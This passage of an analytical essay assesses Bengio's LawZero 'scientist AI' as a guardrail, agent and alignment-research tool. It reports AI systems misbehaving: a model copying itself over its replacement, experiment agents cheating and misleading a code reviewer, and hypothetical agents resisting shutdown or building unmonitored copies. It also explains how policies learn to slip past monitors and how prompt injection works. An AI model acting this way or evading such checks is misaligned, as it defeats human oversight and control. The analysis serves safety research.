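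Insurance could affect whether firms choose agents or systems that only give answers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering AI-related losses, and quotes an insurance technology group's warning that agents have created a new coverage problem. Suppose an agent saves a firm $200,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a large firm might accept the risk without insurance. The same loss could bankrupt a firm worth $3 million, so that firm might well choose a system that only advises its staff.

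Insurers' reluctance to cover AI losses favors a predictor over an agent only if insurers treat advice differently from action. Patriquin describes a general reluctance, which could extend to losses from following bad advice. Insurers might be more willing to cover advice, since a qualified person still makes the decision. But they could also agree to cover agents with good enough safeguards, and a firm would then buy the agent and the safeguard together.

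### How large the market could be

OpenAI's consumer revenue gives a rough estimate of what people already pay for answers. If consumers pay less than $5 billion a quarter and about half of their messages are questions, then questions account for at most $2.5 billion a quarter, or $10 billion a year. That is about 9% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at their third-quarter pace. The estimate leaves out questions from businesses and customers of other companies, but it includes many questions that a probability would not answer.

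A predictor would struggle to earn even this revenue, because people buy answers and other work in one subscription. If each message independently had a 40% chance of being a request for work, 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of people who sent ten messages would have asked only questions. The true share must be higher, since some people use ChatGPT mainly for questions, but most users would probably want a product that can at least write.

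So a non-agentic product could plausibly earn billions of dollars a year, especially if it could both write and predict, but these figures give little reason to expect it to displace agents. LawZero doesn't seem to be counting on displacing them. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of operations, told Patriquin that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models and that a rival to ChatGPT is only a possible later outcome.

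Patriquin cites a forecast by Precedence Research, a market research firm, that worldwide sales of products for managing AI trust, risk and security will reach $21 billion in 2035. Such forecasts are often little more than guesses, but even that sum is less than the $27 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic took in during a single quarter of 2026. Many of the companies buying these products would do so to use more agents.

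## Building an agent out of the predictor

Bengio now plans to meet the demand for agents by building one. In April 2026 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the next step after the guardrail is an agentic version of scientist AI, with the same kind of safety guarantee as the predictor. The agent would use the predictor to identify which actions are likely to reach a goal without causing harm.

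### What changed after 2025

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treated much the same procedure as a danger. A user could repeatedly ask scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and have a program carry out the answers. They listed this alongside designing bioweapons as a way the system could go wrong, and added that somebody might do it by accident. They wanted guardrails, security measures and law to prevent it.

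On the podcast, Bengio said that how he had communicated the idea "could have been better". He had focused on predictors without goals, which people could use as safe oracles, while the world was building agents. Rob Wiblin, the host, writes in his episode summary that the demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection to scientist AI until Bengio's new research.

Bengio is partly right to call this a problem of communication. The main worry in the 2025 paper was that people would build an agent without a guardrail, and the paper already listed the design of safe agents among the uses of scientist AI. But the system without goals, which used to be the alternative to agents, is now also a component of one, and that is quite different from helping researchers design one.

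The safety argument also has to change, from claiming that the system has no goals to claiming that it has no hidden ones. In 2025 the argument relied on removing at least one of the three parts of agency, but a useful agent has all three, so its safety depends on where its goals come from. In Bengio's design, people state the goals openly in the scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the predictor and carries out the chosen actions. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require every choice made outside the predictor to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

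### Choosing an action

The scaffold first collects possible actions. For each one, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal, how likely it is to cause harm, and how reliable each of these estimates is. The scaffold discards actions whose estimates are too unreliable, then blocks any whose risk is above the safety threshold. It carries out the remaining action that is most likely to achieve the goal. The result becomes part of the context for the next round.

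Suppose a hospital's appointment system has crashed, and the staff ask the agent to get it running by morning without losing patient records. The predictor gives these answers, with invented numbers:

| Action | Chance the system runs by morning | Chance of losing records |
|---|---|---|
| Install the maker's latest update | 95% | 4% |
| Replace the damaged files from a backup | 85% | 0.8% |
| Restart the system | 40% | 0.05% |

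The agent installs the update if the safety threshold is 5%, and replaces the files if it is 1%. If the threshold is 0.1%, the agent can only restart the system, which will probably still be down in the morning. Bengio thinks society should set these thresholds according to how much risk it will accept for each kind of harm.

He sometimes combines the two questions into one, asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and the safety goal. An agent that ranked actions by this probability alone would install the update, which achieves both goals with a probability of at least 95% − 4% = 91%, while replacing the files can't do better than 85%. It would do so even if losing the records were a thousand times worse than a morning's delay, so it also needs the separate threshold.

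When data are scarce, a cautious scaffold keeps the agent safe but makes it less useful. Suppose the predictor has seen few repairs like this one and can only estimate that replacing the files has between a 0.2% and a 3% chance of losing records. If the threshold is 1%, the scaffold has to reject the repair, because the risk could be three times the limit. The agent restarts the system instead.

The agent also needs something safe to do when it rejects every action. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares giving an answer with withholding it and assumes withholding is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an agent needs a conservative default action instead. An agent that drafts emails can simply leave the draft unsent. But an agent that has replaced half of a hospital's files can't safely stop partway, so someone has to decide in advance what it should do.

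### Why train the policy and the guardrail together

Scoring every option would take too long in most real tasks. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A practical agent needs a policy, meaning a component that has learned to propose good actions directly.

Companies usually train a policy by rewarding it for results, which is the method Bengio blames for hidden goals. He would instead train it on records of what various agents did and what happened next, so that it learns which actions tend to come before success. Bayes' rule gives one way to write the target:

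P(action | goal reached safely) ∝ P(goal reached safely | action) × P(action)

Here P(action) is the probability of the action in that situation before taking the goal into account. Every term on the right can be estimated from a fixed set of data, so the policy would learn to match a target, as the predictor does, and would not be rewarded for changing the world. Bengio admits that the agent would need retraining to absorb much new experience. Ordinary language models share this problem, and he hopes to borrow other researchers' solutions to it.

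Bengio wants one neural network to serve as both policy and guardrail, answering different questions in each role. Suppose instead that one team trains a policy by rewarding results and another team supplies the guardrail. If the policy is also trained on which proposals the guardrail rejected, it will learn to make proposals that pass. Some of those will be safe, and others will be harmful proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves. People who jailbreak chatbots similarly search for wording that gets past the safeguards. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail is hopeless against a fully adversarial policy, because no guardrail is perfect. A developer who trains both parts can keep the policy from optimising heavily where the guardrail is uncertain.

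The drawback is that the two parts share their blind spots. If the network has never learned that two drugs are dangerous together, it might propose the combination as policy and approve it as guardrail. Bengio agreed in the same interview that a scientist AI monitor would be valuable partly because it is independent of the model it watches. The agentic version loses that independence. He could reply that the main problem with letting a model monitor itself is that it might lie, and his predictor should be honest. This is a good reply to the worry about deception, but an honest network can still lack the knowledge to recognize a danger. Controls outside the network would help with that, and *AI Safety* recommends combining scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. For example, the hospital could deny the agent permission to delete records.

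### Searching for plans also finds mistakes

A plan can score well because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor overrates.

Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the agent considers ten harmful plans, the chance that the predictor approves at least one is about 1%. With 1,000 harmful plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain, even though the predictor is equally accurate in all three cases. The agent may well choose a harmful plan that the predictor has approved, since plans that cut corners often look like the fastest way to the user's goal.

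Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument against ordinary agents in 2025, warning that a powerful planner could turn a small ambiguity in its safety instructions into a disaster. For his own agent, Bengio proposes discarding plans the predictor is unsure about and not training the policy too hard where the guardrail is weak. Discarding uncertain plans relies on the network's confidence being low when its harm estimate is wrong, but a wide enough search could find plans for which both are mistaken. Bengio says his guarantee doesn't formally depend on the confidence estimates, which only improve the odds.

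The agent could also search less. The 2025 paper points out that an agent needs only a good enough plan, not the best one. If the agent in the example never looked at more than twenty plans, the chance of approving a harmful one would be at most 2%. But a short search often fails on hard problems, where good plans are rare, and people most want a powerful agent for those problems.

An agent's search for plans might also find ways around the definition of harm. An agent told not to lose patient records could find a plan that keeps every record but leaves them in a format nobody can open. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one for the predictor, because its training doesn't involve searching for ways around the definition. The predictor is supposed to consider several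 readings of a safety rule, and one of them would probably cover the patient records case. That gives less protection against harms that no reading of the rule includes.

### Many safe steps

An action can pass the guardrail and still contribute to a harmful plan. If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, every action passes a 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one of them causes harm is 63%.

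The obvious remedy is a risk budget for the whole task. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing it among the steps or keeping a running account of it. In a long task, each step's share is very small. The agents that translated Bun saved 6,502 changes. Keeping that project's total risk below 1% would limit the average change to about a one in 650,000 chance of causing harm, and the predictor would have to be accurate at probabilities that small. A developer could instead let the agent work freely on an isolated copy of the code and reserve most of the risk budget for the decision to release it. This works only if the isolation holds and if someone, or the predictor, can judge the finished product.

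Steps that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. An agent might open a second account, copy its own files there as a backup, and silence an alarm that goes off too often. Each step could be routine maintenance, but the result is an unmonitored copy of the agent. To catch this, the scaffold has to give the predictor the history of earlier actions and ask about the whole plan. The 2026 paper allows for such a history but leaves open how limits on single steps add up to a limit on the whole sequence. It says that anyone deploying the system must establish this for their own case.

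No method can determine whether an agent is safe for every possible agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls an agent's policy unsafe on an input if the agent ever asks to run a program from a list of dangerous ones. It describes a policy that runs a program not on the list and, if that program stops, runs one that is. The policy is safe exactly when the first program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether a program stops for all programs. The result matters less for Bengio's agent because he promises a low probability of harm, not a proof of safety, and a developer can limit how many steps the agent takes. But it does rule out a universal checker that would make the predictor's judgement unnecessary.

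### A guarantee without a published proof

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, under the guarantee, both the predictor and the agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a goal that is harmful and difficult. He calls a goal difficult if a network with random settings could achieve it only by astronomical luck.

The proof that Bengio and colleagues published in the summer of 2026 covers only the predictor, and they leave the safety case for agents built on it to future work. LawZero does not seem to have published a paper on the agentic version since then, so the claim that the same kind of mathematics works for an agent still rests on what Bengio said in the interview.

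Extending the proof to agents could be difficult. The published bound, C × R, stays low only if training does not greatly multiply the initial share of dangerous predictors. The main reason to expect this is that training does not push the predictor towards any outcome. An agent's training has to favour actions that achieve users' goals, and some harmful actions help achieve them. For example, an agent that has to keep a service running is more likely to succeed if it prevents people from switching it off. If the initial share were one in a billion and training for users' goals could multiply it by a hundred million, the bound would be 10%.

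Bengio replies that training would penalise departures from the Bayesian predictor, including its estimates of harm, and so would push the agent away from bad behaviour. Adding random noise during training should also help. This argument is reasonable, and the fixed target in Bayes' rule supports it. But it lacks a demonstration that the penalty for harm outweighs the advantage that some harmful actions bring, at every stage of training and for policies that are only approximately right.

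Ordinary business practice could also break the conditions. Under the 2026 paper's conditions, developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by what happens after people start using them. A company selling agents would naturally test several versions on customers' tasks and keep the one that completed the most. If that version did best because it had found a gap in the guardrail, the company would be selecting for the behaviour the training was designed to avoid.

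Agents would also encounter more hostile text than a predictor that answers one user's questions. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to send the reader's passwords to a stranger. Scientist AI should treat that instruction as something the page's author wrote, not as a command to follow, which is an advantage over systems that read data and commands in the same form. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but their proof does not cover such attacks.

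### The effect on the strategy

If the agent works, scientist AI becomes much easier to sell. A company could offer the same service it offers now, with a better reason to trust it, and people would not have to relay the predictor's answers by hand. Bengio expects the agent to be more capable than today's agents because it would reason in explicit steps and learn what causes what, but nobody has tested this. He plans to compare small models of equal size, which would provide useful evidence about the predictor but less about how well the agent would handle long tasks.

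The agent is also the most demanding part of the programme. Bengio thinks a guardrail could need less computing power than the system it checks, since it specialises in predicting harm. The agent would need a network and a training budget close to the largest in the industry, which LawZero can't afford. He told 80,000 Hours that building it "might take more years than months". The guardrail is supposed to allow time for that work.

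Bengio's plan to build an agent from the predictor weakens the argument that society can do without agents. A predictor alone may still be enough for much of medicine and forecasting. But Bengio is the leading advocate of AI without agency, and when he says that his next step is an agent, companies can reasonably answer that the dispute is now about which agents to build. Governments would also find it harder to defend a blanket ban on agents, because it would forbid the later stages of his programme.

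Turning a safe predictor into an unsafe agent also takes little work. The predictor is hard to build, but the scaffold is a fairly short program by comparison. Someone with a copy of the predictor could keep the question about the user's goal and delete the question about harm. Bengio acknowledges that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and no guarantee about how the developer trained the system would prevent that.

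## Using scientist AI to check the actions of agents

If scientist AI serves as a guardrail, customers can keep the agents they already use instead of switching to an AI that only answers questions. The guardrail will sometimes block harmless work, so scientist AI must estimate the risk of individual actions well enough to justify this.

Companies already test agents before releasing them. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says the law should require such tests but that they are not sufficient. Tests can show that an agent is dangerous, but an agent might pass only because the testers didn't think of the right situation. A guardrail only has to judge the action an agent proposes, which ought to be easier than covering every situation in advance.

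### Turning a safety rule into a decision

In the 2025 paper's procedure, Scientist AI lists the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose an online shop tells its agent never to share customers' private data, and the agent proposes to send a courier firm a list of names and addresses. The rule could forbid giving outsiders any customer data, or only data they don't need. The list certainly breaks the rule on the stricter reading. If the guardrail treats that reading as plausible, it will block the list, and the shop won't be able to deliver anything.

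The guardrail could instead weight each reading by its probability. If there is a 2% chance that the shop meant the strict reading, and the other reading allows the list, the risk is 2%. The choice between these methods matters a lot, and it introduces a second threshold for how improbable a reading must be before the guardrail ignores it. The three steps don't set this threshold. The shop can avoid the problem here by writing a clearer rule, but not in situations it hasn't foreseen.

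A rejection doesn't have to end the task. Bengio and colleagues suggest passing the task to a simpler AI with narrower limits, or asking a person. They would also reject requests that rest on a nearly impossible premise, because the predictor's answers become unreliable there. The probability of harm given a premise is

P(harm | premise) = P(harm and premise) / P(premise)

If the premise has a probability of one in a billion, an error of one in ten billion in the numerator changes the conditional probability by ten percentage points.

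### A cautious bound on the true risk

Averaging over theories can understate the real risk, because several theories that predict no harm can outweigh a true one that predicts harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for an estimate that would not be too low. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts on the highest risk any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

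Real theories are not equally credible, so the guardrail has to decide which of them deserve a veto. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files, and three theories fit what the guardrail knows about them:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the files | 70% | 0.1% |
| An auditor will ask for the files | 25% | 2% |
| The billing system reads the files | 5% | 60% |

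The average risk is 3.6%. The first rule in the 2024 paper multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm as the estimate. The billing theory has the largest product, 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the estimate is 60%. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations this estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. It also doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

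The second rule works without independent observations. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept, provided that α < δ × P(true theory)

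P(true theory) is the probability the true theory had before any data came in. In the example, an α of 0.1 removes the billing theory, because its 5% is less than a tenth of the total, so the estimate is 2%. An α of 0.04 keeps the theory, and the estimate rises to 60%.

Both proofs assume that the true theory is among the candidates and starts with some probability, that someone has specified what counts as harm, and that a computer can calculate the posterior. Another problem with the second proof is that α depends on how probable the true theory was beforehand. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), if the true theory started at one in a thousand, α must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of about one in 20,000 could block an action. Under a prior that favours short theories, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe might start at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

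A realistic theory of even a small office would need far more than 100 bits. With α that low, some surviving theory will predict harm from almost anything the agent could do, so a guardrail that met the proof's conditions exactly would probably block most useful work. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

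The researchers also tested the rules in a simulated game. On each turn, an agent chooses one of ten options with uncertain rewards, favouring those it expects to be most rewarding. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game, so the most attractive options are also the most dangerous. The agent had to consider at most 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to check them all. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns.

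When α was close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the game often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. This is a weak result for the cautious rule, since the test left out the hardest problem, calculating the posterior.

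Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%, because risks that are acceptable on one turn add up over 25 turns.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Guardrails on real agents would have to deal with much rarer harms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and one in 100,000 of them would cause harm. The guardrail catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, the agents would attempt 10 harmful actions a day, and the guardrail would miss one every 10 days, or about 36 a year. It would also block about 1,000 harmless actions a day.

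Only about one in a hundred blocked actions would have caused harm. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each blocked action, the company needs ten or eleven full-time reviewers. With so many false alarms, they might well stop looking carefully. If they wrongly approved a tenth of the harmful actions the guardrail had caught, about one a day would get through, ten times as many as the guardrail missed.

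Whether the guardrail saves money depends on how much each harmful action costs. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 in delay and review, and a harmful action costs $100,000. Without the guardrail, the company would lose $1 million a day. With it, the company would lose about $10,000 a day to missed harms and another $10,000 to false alarms. But if a harmful action costs only $500, the company would lose $5,000 a day without the guardrail, half the $10,000 that false alarms would cost with it.

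A stricter threshold catches more harmful actions but also causes more false alarms. Suppose one catches 99.9% of harmful actions but blocks 1% of harmless ones. The company would suffer about four harmful actions a year instead of 36, and the guardrail would block 10,000 harmless actions a day. Each day, the stricter threshold would prevent 0.09 more harmful actions, but its 9,000 extra false alarms would cost $90,000, so it is worthwhile only if each harmful action costs more than $1 million.

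If the predictor is well calibrated, the company can calculate the threshold as the doctor did for biopsies, by dividing the cost of blocking an action by the cost of the harm. If blocking an action costs $10 and the harm would cost $100,000, the threshold is one in 10,000. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, it is one in a billion.

Nobody could check by observation whether the predictor estimates risks as low as one in a billion accurately. To be 95% confident that a risk is below one in n, a tester needs to see about 3n cases without harm. That is 30,000 cases for a threshold of one in 10,000 and three billion for one in a billion. People would most want a guardrail against the rarest and worst harms, but for those they would have to rely mainly on the theoretical argument that the predictor is honest.

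In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead apply the threshold to the increase in the log-odds of harm compared with withholding the answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Using the increase means that risks that exist anyway don't count against an action. For rare harms, though, the increase depends roughly on how many times the action multiplies the risk, however small the risk is. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the log-odds by the same amount as raising it from 1% to about 9%, although the second action adds about 9,000 times as much risk. A single threshold would therefore either block many trivial actions or allow some serious ones, unless the operator adjusts it to the situation.

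The company could also reduce false alarms by checking fewer actions. Some actions, such as reading a file in an isolated copy of the system, can do no harm. If the company knew that 99% of its agents' actions were of this kind, it could check only the other 10,000. At the same error rate, false alarms would fall from 1,000 a day to about 10. But the error rate would probably rise, because the remaining actions are harder to judge.

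The 99% and 0.1% in this example are optimistic by present standards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, tested four commercial guardrails, including their own company's. Theirs came first, catching 96.5% of the threats and passing 90.4% of the harmless cases. At those rates, a guardrail would block about 96,000 of the million actions by mistake. Ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms than a security test, but the rate would have to fall about a hundredfold to match the example.

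Another recent test measured how blocking affects an agent's work. *AgentGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail for coding agents, and three reviewers judged its effect on 300 runs of 100 tasks. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs (43%). It made things worse in 32, mostly by stopping harmless work, though in seven it led to abnormal behaviour that the agent hadn't shown without it. Altogether, 55 runs lost some harmless work, including some where the guardrail also prevented an abnormal action. The tasks must have been unusually risky for the guardrail to help so often, so the rate of lost work can't be applied directly to everyday use. But the losses support the paper's conclusion that the main remaining problem is getting an agent to continue safely after a block instead of giving up.

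### Whether the guardrail has to match the agent

In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it is essential for the guardrail to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. The 2025 paper sets the same requirement, because a more capable agent could more easily get around its guardrail. LawZero's first guardrails may well not meet this requirement. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero planned to start from open-source models, and Bengio told reporters that the aim was to demonstrate the method and persuade others to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems.

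A guardrail that lags behind the agent is a problem even if the agent has no bad intentions, because the agent may propose things the guardrail can't evaluate. Suppose an agent designs new control software for a chemical plant, and the guardrail lacks the chemistry knowledge to distinguish a safe design from a dangerous one. If one design in 100,000 is dangerous, the guardrail could assign every design a risk of one in 100,000. These estimates would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because a guardrail that blocks only designs with a risk above one in 10,000 would approve them all.

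Under the cautious rules from 2024, by contrast, a guardrail that knows little chemistry would block nearly all designs, because it can't rule out the theories on which they cause an explosion. This is safer, but the plant would get little benefit from having a brilliant agent. In either case, a guardrail that is honest about its uncertainty still needs to know enough chemistry to judge the designs.

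Still, "at least as smart" is probably too strong as a general requirement, because recognising harm is often easier than doing the work. A guardrail can detect that a command deletes the only copy of a hospital's records without being able to write the hospital's software. It can also spend longer on the few decisions where a mistake would do great damage. But it does need to predict the consequences of the agent's proposals as well as the agent can. This is easy when the proposal is to delete records, but very hard when the guardrail has to find a subtle flaw in half a million lines of new code.

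Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail has to match it. One answer is that a predictor only scores proposals, so something else has to come up with them. Another is that companies already have agents and want to keep using them. Both answers are good for now, but they get weaker as the predictor improves. Once it can judge everything the best agents propose, Bengio's plan to build an agent out of it starts to look more attractive than using it to guard someone else's. So the guardrail is most useful in a middle period, when the predictor is good enough to judge agents but nobody has yet turned it into a competitive agent.

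If the guardrail can't keep up with the agent, the safe response is to limit the agent to tasks the guardrail can evaluate and to rely on other controls for the rest. The agent's usefulness then depends on the guardrail's ability as well as its own, and any improvement that takes the agent beyond what the guardrail can evaluate is wasted or unsafe.

### The monitors companies already use

Companies can already check their agents without scientist AI. Datadog, a software company, built a guardrail that examines every prompt, output and tool call and blocks harmful actions before they happen. Mola, Guo and Potts describe it in *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* as part of the company's own work on AI security. OpenAI's *agentic governance cookbook* shows developers how to put guardrails on an assistant for a private equity firm and test them on simulated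 attacks and ordinary requests.

Many such monitors are language models, often of the same general kind as the agents they check. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a model with written instructions to check agents that operate a computer. The monitor receives the user's request, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the agent can often continue without a person's help.

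This procedure is close to the one Bengio and colleagues propose, so scientist AI's advantage has to come from better judgements. It would return a probability, which lets the operator choose a threshold for each kind of harm, but a company could also ask a language model for a probability and correct it against past results. The more distinctive claim is that scientist AI would be honest, whereas a monitor that learned by imitating people may have picked up goals that distort its judgement.

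A convincing comparison would test both monitors on the same proposed actions, at the same false-alarm rate and with the same amount of computation, and count the harmful actions each misses. If the false-alarm rates differed, one monitor could miss fewer just by blocking more. The test would also need many harmful actions. If one monitor misses 1% and the other 0.5%, a test with 1,000 harmful actions would find about ten misses against five, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would find about 100 against 50, which is unlikely to be chance. The company with ten harmful actions a day would need nearly three years to collect 10,000, so testers would have to construct most of them and hope that they resemble real ones.

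Scientist AI could be a valuable monitor even if it is no more accurate than a language model, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose each misses 1% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01%, and the company will suffer about one harmful action every three years instead of 36 a year. If they miss the same actions, adding the second monitor prevents no further harm. Blocking every action that either monitor flags could also double the false alarms, to about 2,000 a day. But a language model from a different developer might also make different mistakes, and it would be much easier to obtain. Scientist AI should therefore be judged by whether adding it prevents more harm than adding a second language model.

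Testers could examine honesty more directly by including cases where a monitor with its own goals would have a reason to misjudge the risk. For example, an agent might propose an action that would lead the company to replace the monitor. If language models overestimated the risk of such actions and scientist AI did not, that would be good evidence for Bengio's central claim. If neither overestimated it, scientist AI would have to be more accurate or cheaper to be the better monitor.

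Nobody can run these tests on the full design until someone trains it. The 2024 game compared guardrail rules with one another, not with a language model, and the 2026 safety paper is theoretical. LawZero could test its short-term fallback, a fine-tuned language model, sooner. A good result would show that listing readings and estimating probabilities makes a better monitor, but it would provide little evidence about whether training from scratch makes a more honest one.

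## Using scientist AI for alignment research

Bengio wants scientist AI to help work out whether a superintelligent agent can be made safe, and how, before anyone builds one. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues break this into smaller questions: whether assurances of safety could be certain or only probabilistic, which experiments would distinguish between competing answers, and whether researchers could proceed in steps, with strong assurance before each one that it won't be a disaster.

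They would not trust an ordinary agent with this work, because it could hide a back door in its successor. Suppose reviewers closely read a random tenth of the code that will train the next model. If an honest mistake recurs in 20 places, they have an 88% chance of seeing it. A deliberate back door may need only one place, in which case they have a 90% chance of missing it.

Bengio has turned this argument into a request to AI companies. "Please don't use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation," he told 80,000 Hours, calling it a crazy and dangerous bet. He thinks passing tests is not enough to earn trust, because models can often detect when they are being tested. He does not object to all AI research by AI, but he wants any system that does it to be honest. The same standard would apply to building scientist AI if engineers had untrusted agents write its training code.

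There is some evidence that a model might interfere with its successor. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio discusses the test in which a model copied itself over its replacement. He points out that the situation was ordinary, since every AI system is eventually replaced. But hiding a back door from expert reviewers is much harder than copying a file, so the test is better evidence of what a model might try than of what it could do undetected.

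Even if scientist AI is honest, the argument for using it in alignment research needs three more premises. The system must provide useful information about models nobody has built. Alignment research must lack the judgement that the system can supply. And the system's answers must speed up the work on making agents safe more than they speed up the development of dangerous ones.

### What frontier developers are doing

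Frontier developers already give much of their research to agents. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work goes to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

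People still provide most of the direction. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. These are OpenAI's own measurements, which it calls preliminary.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because the same system could do alignment research. It says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully takes over its own improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist published a call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time.

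OpenAI and Bengio both want AI to help solve alignment, but they disagree about whether agents trained by current methods can be trusted with the work.

### Two tests of AI researchers

Agents can already do some alignment research well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again.

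The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closed. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. For example, a method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

An agent that closed none of the gap on the third benchmark would score zero, so it couldn't succeed by improving on only one.

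For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. With that many attempts, luck alone would raise the top score. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

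The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports as a success. However, the reviewer and the model that confirmed the suspected cases were also Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had a hidden goal, it might well have approved work that served that goal, which is Bengio's worry.

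In another experiment, which came close to what Bengio asks companies not to do, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not change the training method, which limited what it could have hidden.

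Agents did much worse on research without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer each one. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

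The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with over half the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

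Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better, but their main runs already used Opus 4.8, the model that did so well for Chen and colleagues. It probably did better there because the benchmarks showed the agents after every attempt whether they were making progress. Alignment research on superintelligence has no such benchmark, so a trustworthy judge would be most valuable there.

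### One question worked through

Alignment research would also be the hardest work to judge well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that research agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them were trying to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they rely on indirect tests. Those tests often share flaws, so an assessment that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

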